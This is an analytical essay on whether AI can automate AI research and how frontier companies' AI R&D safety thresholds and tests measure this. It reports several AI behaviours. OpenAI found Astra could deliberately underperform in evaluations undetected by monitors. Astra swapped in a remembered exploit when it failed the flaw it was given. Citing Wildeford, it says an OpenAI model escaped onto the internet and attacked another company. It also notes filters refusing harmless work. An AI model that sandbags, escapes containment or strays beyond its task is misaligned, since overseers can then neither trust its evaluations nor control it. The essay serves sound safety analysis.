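The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can transform AI research despite these weaknesses. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. His argument runs roughly as follows:

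1. AI systems went from struggling with school contests to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, in a subject where computers can check answers.
2. They did it through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without having to ask deep questions or found new areas of mathematics.
3. AI research has its own checkable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.
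4. AI companies want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake, so this kind of problem-solving is worth even more to them than to mathematicians.
5. Methods that people develop for one target usually help with others. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.
6. Once AI does the research, a single year could therefore bring as much general progress as the years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

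The record of 2026 supports the first two premises well. Many of the famous results combined known ideas, and none depended on AI choosing an important question. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions. Patel treated this objection as support for his argument, replying that AI had solved a Millennium problem without that ability.

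A low success rate is also less of a problem for an AI company than for a mathematician. OpenAI claimed full solutions to about 6% of the problems it tried for its October release. At that rate, a mathematician who cares about one conjecture will usually be disappointed, but a company with a long list of possible improvements can use whichever ones work. If testing an idea costs $10,000 and 6% of ideas succeed, each success costs about $170,000, which a leading company can easily afford.

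Patel's fourth premise relies partly on the history of the transformer. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. This may be right, but Douglas is working backwards from a design we now know works, and that hindsight makes an open problem look much more like a curated one. Researchers at the time had many other combinations to try and no assurance that any of them would work.

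### No proof checker, and slow experiments

Patel's critics mostly attack the third premise. A model's score on unseen text is objective, but researchers want to know whether a method will make a large future model better, and they can find out only by training that model.

Even measuring a small improvement takes repeated experiments. If results again vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point per run, researchers need about 16 runs with a new method and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. For a half-point gain, they need about 63 of each. If a run took 100 GPU-hours, an agent's budget in InnovationEval would allow 30 runs, slightly fewer than the 32 needed to test for a one-point gain. On CIFAR-10, where a run takes two seconds, the same GPU time would allow more than five million runs.

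Noise also lets false discoveries through. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 20 are real improvements. A test that detects 80% of the real improvements and wrongly passes 5% of the other changes will pass 16 real improvements and 49 useless changes. Proofs checked in Lean avoid this problem because Lean rejects invalid proofs.

But the company can test the 65 changes that passed again. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave about 13 real improvements and two or three useless changes. Noise therefore makes automated AI research more expensive but not impossible, and the added expense depends mainly on the cost of a run. If each of the 1,000 changes needs 16 runs of 10 GPU-hours, at $2 an hour, the first round costs $320,000, not counting runs of the old method. With runs of 10,000 GPU-hours, it would cost $320 million. Companies will prefer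 to do most of the work on small models and hope that the improvements carry over to large ones, though they don't always.

Somebody also has to define the goal. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses this objection by discussing a comment from Cindy Wu, who thinks that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can pursue without gaming them. If she is right, the hard part of AI research is stating the problem precisely, whereas a conjecture on Erdős's list already has a precise statement.

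Patel replies that good measures already exist or are easy to think of, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open problems in mathematics it solves. He also cites a study he commissioned of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

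This answer is good for pre-training, where predicting unseen text is both the goal and the score, but weaker for abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure. METR's staff tested almost exactly the skill Wu describes when they asked models to design evaluations, and it was among the models' weakest skills. If models keep improving as they did from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar, Wu's objection may not hold for long.

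The last two premises concern what happens after AI has taken over the research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature. If so, AI that is skilled at well-scored tasks would produce models that are better at those tasks but much less improved at everything else.

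### A measured speed-up at Anthropic

METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February.

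Outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up also refers to scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Most benchmarks consist of curated problems, so progress on the index could double while progress on judgement doesn't.

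Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely confirmed METR's findings, became more sceptical in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers had much more computing power for experiments, which would have sped up progress even without better AI. He also points out that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly think the delays will come after that research is automated, for instance from a lack of data from other fields.

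### What forecasters expect

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss what would happen if AI systems took over AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects the systems to use that supply so much more efficiently that progress speeds up enormously. Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, and gives Kokotajlo's scenario a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Mathematics is little help in deciding who is right, because a solver can look for a proof by thinking alone, while AI research needs experiments.

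The table shows their forecasts alongside others, including those from a panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
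| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

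The forecasts differ by less than the dates suggest, because they are about different events. The panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many whose work no program can score, so the date depends on the slowest occupation. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before almost all of AI's famous results on open problems. But Erdil made his forecast after the Riemann proof, and his median is still 2040.

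### How earlier forecasts have done

In mid-2026, Dan Romik forecast that breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. He was largely right for about three months. The unit distance disproof, the Jacobian counterexample, the Hadamard matrix and the Navier–Stokes solution were all counterexamples or rare objects, though not all were short.

The two long proofs about the zeros of the zeta function, in October and November, then refuted Romik's forecast about breakthroughs. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release, but that percentage alone doesn't refute the forecast, because many of the other results were minor. Romik was right that objects are easier to check than proofs, but he underestimated how soon AI would produce long proofs and, in the Riemann case, write them in a form that a computer could check.

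In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Daniel Litt predicted that AI would settle mildly interesting conjectures within a year. His prediction was correct but much too modest. Both mathematicians underestimated how well AI would do on problems with precise statements and checkable answers.

Forecasts about research without a score have turned out differently. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators, who gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Neither of the two papers did. The collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering, but ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

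*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, looks too cautious or far too bold depending on the measure. Mowshowitz considers the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) instead compares the scenario with the length of the real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks are more than a hundred times as long. The comparison is rough, because company staff choose which tasks to give their models and METR's tasks are more standardized. But forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks need to explain a gap that large before applying the trend to research that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

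## What the difference means for safety thresholds

The leading AI companies have said they will take extra precautions once their models can do much of the work of AI research. They worry mainly about speed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that every other threat it lists, including help with biological weapons, could then develop very quickly.

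Each company therefore sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it plans to add safeguards, and checks whether new models have reached it. The threshold concerns the ability to do research, where nobody knows the answers in advance, but most of the available tests are curated problems or tasks that a program can score.

### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's threshold has two conditions, and either is enough. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that AI progress is twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

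In Anthropic's example of doubling, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, two years' gains arrive in one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of progress in algorithms.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches the High level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation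 of its approach.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates speed from ability. One level applies when a model has sped up AI progress substantially compared with the past. The other applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. A revision in April 2026 merged this area with misalignment, the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

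| Level | Ability | Speed | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces all researchers and engineers | Twice the normal rate | Logging and monitoring of all AI development, ambitious security projects, outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Acts as a strong engineering assistant | None | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 rate | Safeguards during development too |
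| Google DeepMind | Replaces any team that improves AI | Substantially above past rates | A safety case that a governance body approves, and strong protection against theft |

The last entry is based on a summary by ConductAtlas. Google DeepMind (2025) has also extended its process to large-scale internal use of such models, because a model can speed up research without being released to the public.

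According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version still recommends that every frontier developer be able to show, for instance, that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. But Anthropic now says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own while competitors continue.

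An AI could meet a speed condition without having any new ideas if it did enough of the routine work. To replace every researcher, it would also have to choose the research questions. OpenAI's Critical level is harder to interpret. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the company for never defining a "superhuman research-scientist". It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card included outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement.

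### The evidence in the system cards

Companies publish their judgements in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of AI R&D.

| Test | Task | Does someone already have an answer? | Can the score reflect a new discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Yes | No |
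| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Only a baseline to beat | Yes |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model as quickly as possible | Yes, a human record | Yes |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small model in five hours on one GPU | Yes, the developer's own version | No |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Compete on 72 machine-learning problems | Yes, a set of strong solutions | Only as a top rank |

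Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs (78%), each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days. OpenAI judged this result below its indicative threshold for High. On PostTrainBench Lite, a model earns full marks for matching the developer's own post-trained version and no extra credit for finding a much better recipe.

None of the five tests requires a model to choose a research question. Six debugging tasks come closest. In these, the model has to notice misbehaviour from real experiments without being told what to look for, but OpenAI's researchers had already found that misbehaviour.

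OpenAI had replaced two older measures, Monorepo-Bench and OPQA. Models were saturating Monorepo-Bench. OPQA was based on problems that had delayed OpenAI's own researchers, but some of its questions turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions, and unsolvable questions in a safety test make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic relies on broader evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what supported Anthropic's judgement in February 2026: internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI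 could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic wrote in July that Claude Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing its researchers, and in September it rated Mythos 5.1 well below its human staff, so the dispute is now about speed.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

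METR later estimated, from its own investigation at Anthropic, that the company was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

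Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's findings already meet it. A few days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, and decided they did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the company's judgements on biology and misalignment but objected to its decision on this threshold.

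Measuring speed still depends on curated problems, because METR's 1.9 figure comes from an index of benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not extend to messier work.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench and judged that the model had not reached the company's AI R&D levels (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). That report predates Gemini 4 by about a year. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

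### What a pass or a failure shows

**Failing a curated test** is the best evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the tester knows that the task is possible. For example, Epoch AI's agents failed to match a published training method even when they had the paper, which showed that the target was achievable. But failure is good evidence only if the test is sound and the model tries. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, the model could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra does this unprompted in its AI R&D tests, but a company that relies on failure as proof of safety has to rule out deliberate underperformance.

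Passing a curated test shows that the model can produce the answer, though perhaps not in the way the tester intended. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest effort setting. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score. Even a genuine pass can cover only part of the job, such as fixing a bug in an experiment that someone else designed.

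Solving an open problem is strong evidence of ability, because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had. OpenAI used such a test for cybersecurity. It gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. It took control of the kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity.

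Success on one kind of open problem is weaker evidence of success on another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. That is impressive, but it does little to help estimate how much the model speeds up AI research.

A model may fail an open problem because the problem has no solution, because the budget was too small, or because the model lacks the ability, and the tester usually can't tell which. Suppose a tester gives a model 20 open problems, eight of which have no solution, and a model with the dangerous ability would have a 5% chance of solving each of the other 12 on the tester's budget. A model with the ability would then fail all 20 problems 54% of the time (0.95¹²). A tester who initially put the chance that the model had the ability at 50% should still put it at 35% after the model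 fails all 20.

Astra's cybersecurity results show how much can depend on the test setup. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges using real software and hardware, without internet access. Astra solved 86 but never broke into a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had web access, the highest effort setting and up to 64 subagents, and it broke into hardened targets. The targets differed, so the setup may not fully explain the gap, but anyone who had seen only the failures in Irregular's tests would have underestimated the model.

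Test budgets are a particular problem for AI R&D thresholds because a developer can spend far more than a tester. Four models solved none of Bloom's Erdős problems in September, but people and AI systems with larger budgets had solved a quarter of them by the end of October. A company can give its own research problems the kind of effort that OpenAI gave Navier–Stokes, so a model's failure on a small budget is weak evidence about what it can do in the company's research.

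### False alarms and missed abilities

A company that relies on curated scores may warn of an ability before its models have it. No company seems to have declared an AI R&D threshold crossed for this reason and then withdrawn the claim, but Anthropic nearly had to. Early in 2026, models were close to saturating its automated AI R&D tests. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* quotes it as saying that "confidently ruling this out is becoming difficult". On those scores alone, the model might have seemed able to replace researchers. Months later, agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 wrote the two machine-learning papers that experts rejected for poor judgement.

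A false alarm delays useful products and makes the next warning easier to ignore. Precautions can cause problems even without a formal alarm. *Behold Mythos!* describes filters on Claude Fable 5 that look for requests about building cutting-edge AI, among other subjects, and can refuse them or pass them to a weaker model. Some of the people affected will be doing harmless work.

The opposite error is to miss an ability because no test required it. The clearest example may be from cybersecurity. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code in July 2026, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was then treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. The benchmarks it had used for that level were exercises with planted flaws and a collection of published flaws, so neither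 required a model to find a flaw that nobody knew about.

Wildeford argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system. OpenAI may therefore have applied its definition correctly and still failed to anticipate what the model would do. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model, and it later used the browser and kernel tests to settle whether Astra had that capability.

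Anthropic's July models may be a second case where a threshold crossing was missed, but for a different reason. The company had evidence of acceleration and reported that the acceleration fell short of the threshold, while METR thought the same evidence was compatible with crossing it. An open-ended test might not have helped, because the disagreement was about how to measure a rate close to the threshold.

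A speed condition can detect abilities that no test covers, but it does so late, because progress has to speed up before anyone can measure the change, and new models come out only every few months. If the pace of progress doubles and a company takes six months to notice, it will already have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

### Whether danger depends on new ideas

The difference between curated and open problems matters little for risk if AI can cause harm, or speed up research, by applying known methods on a large scale. Anthropic's biological thresholds partly reflect this, since a model can need strict safeguards without being able to discover anything. The first threshold concerns helping people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and the second concerns helping develop new ones. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first but not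 the second.

The acceleration at Anthropic also supports this. Its models have helped speed up progress while they were, by its own account, far from replacing its researchers. Cotra estimates how much help it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Better algorithms supply only part of that progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, much as in Anthropic's own example. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, the work has to go four to nine times as fast, because research speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in work.

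Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because METR has found such self-reports unreliable and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. But if the estimate is even roughly right, AI has transformed the pace of research before anyone has shown that it can choose good research questions.

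The argument that new ideas matter a great deal is that the work AI doesn't speed up limits overall progress. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time on coding and experiments and 20% on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole job takes 28% as long, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the first part took no time at all, the speed-up could never exceed five times. The growing difficulty of ideas that Cotra describes then becomes a serious obstacle, because AI has to help more and more just to sustain the doubled pace. AI that only carries out people's ideas would reach its limit, and progress would slow again.

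But the 80% in this example is a guess. A tenfold speed-up would be impossible if people still did more than a tenth of the original work at their old pace. If Cotra's estimate is right, either choosing and interpreting took little of researchers' time or AI already helps with them. A company that can easily run many experiments can also make up for poor judgement by trying many mediocre ideas instead of a few good ones. METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is also evidence against such a limit.

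The stronger case is that the difference matters little for deciding when to add safeguards. Known methods can be dangerous, and a company can meet a threshold based on the speed of progress while people still supply the ideas. Anthropic and its critics disagree over whether progress has doubled, and testing whether Claude can pose a good question would not settle that. Such a test would be more useful for predicting whether the acceleration will continue after the easy improvements run out. None of the five AI R&D tests in Astra's system card measures this ability, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.
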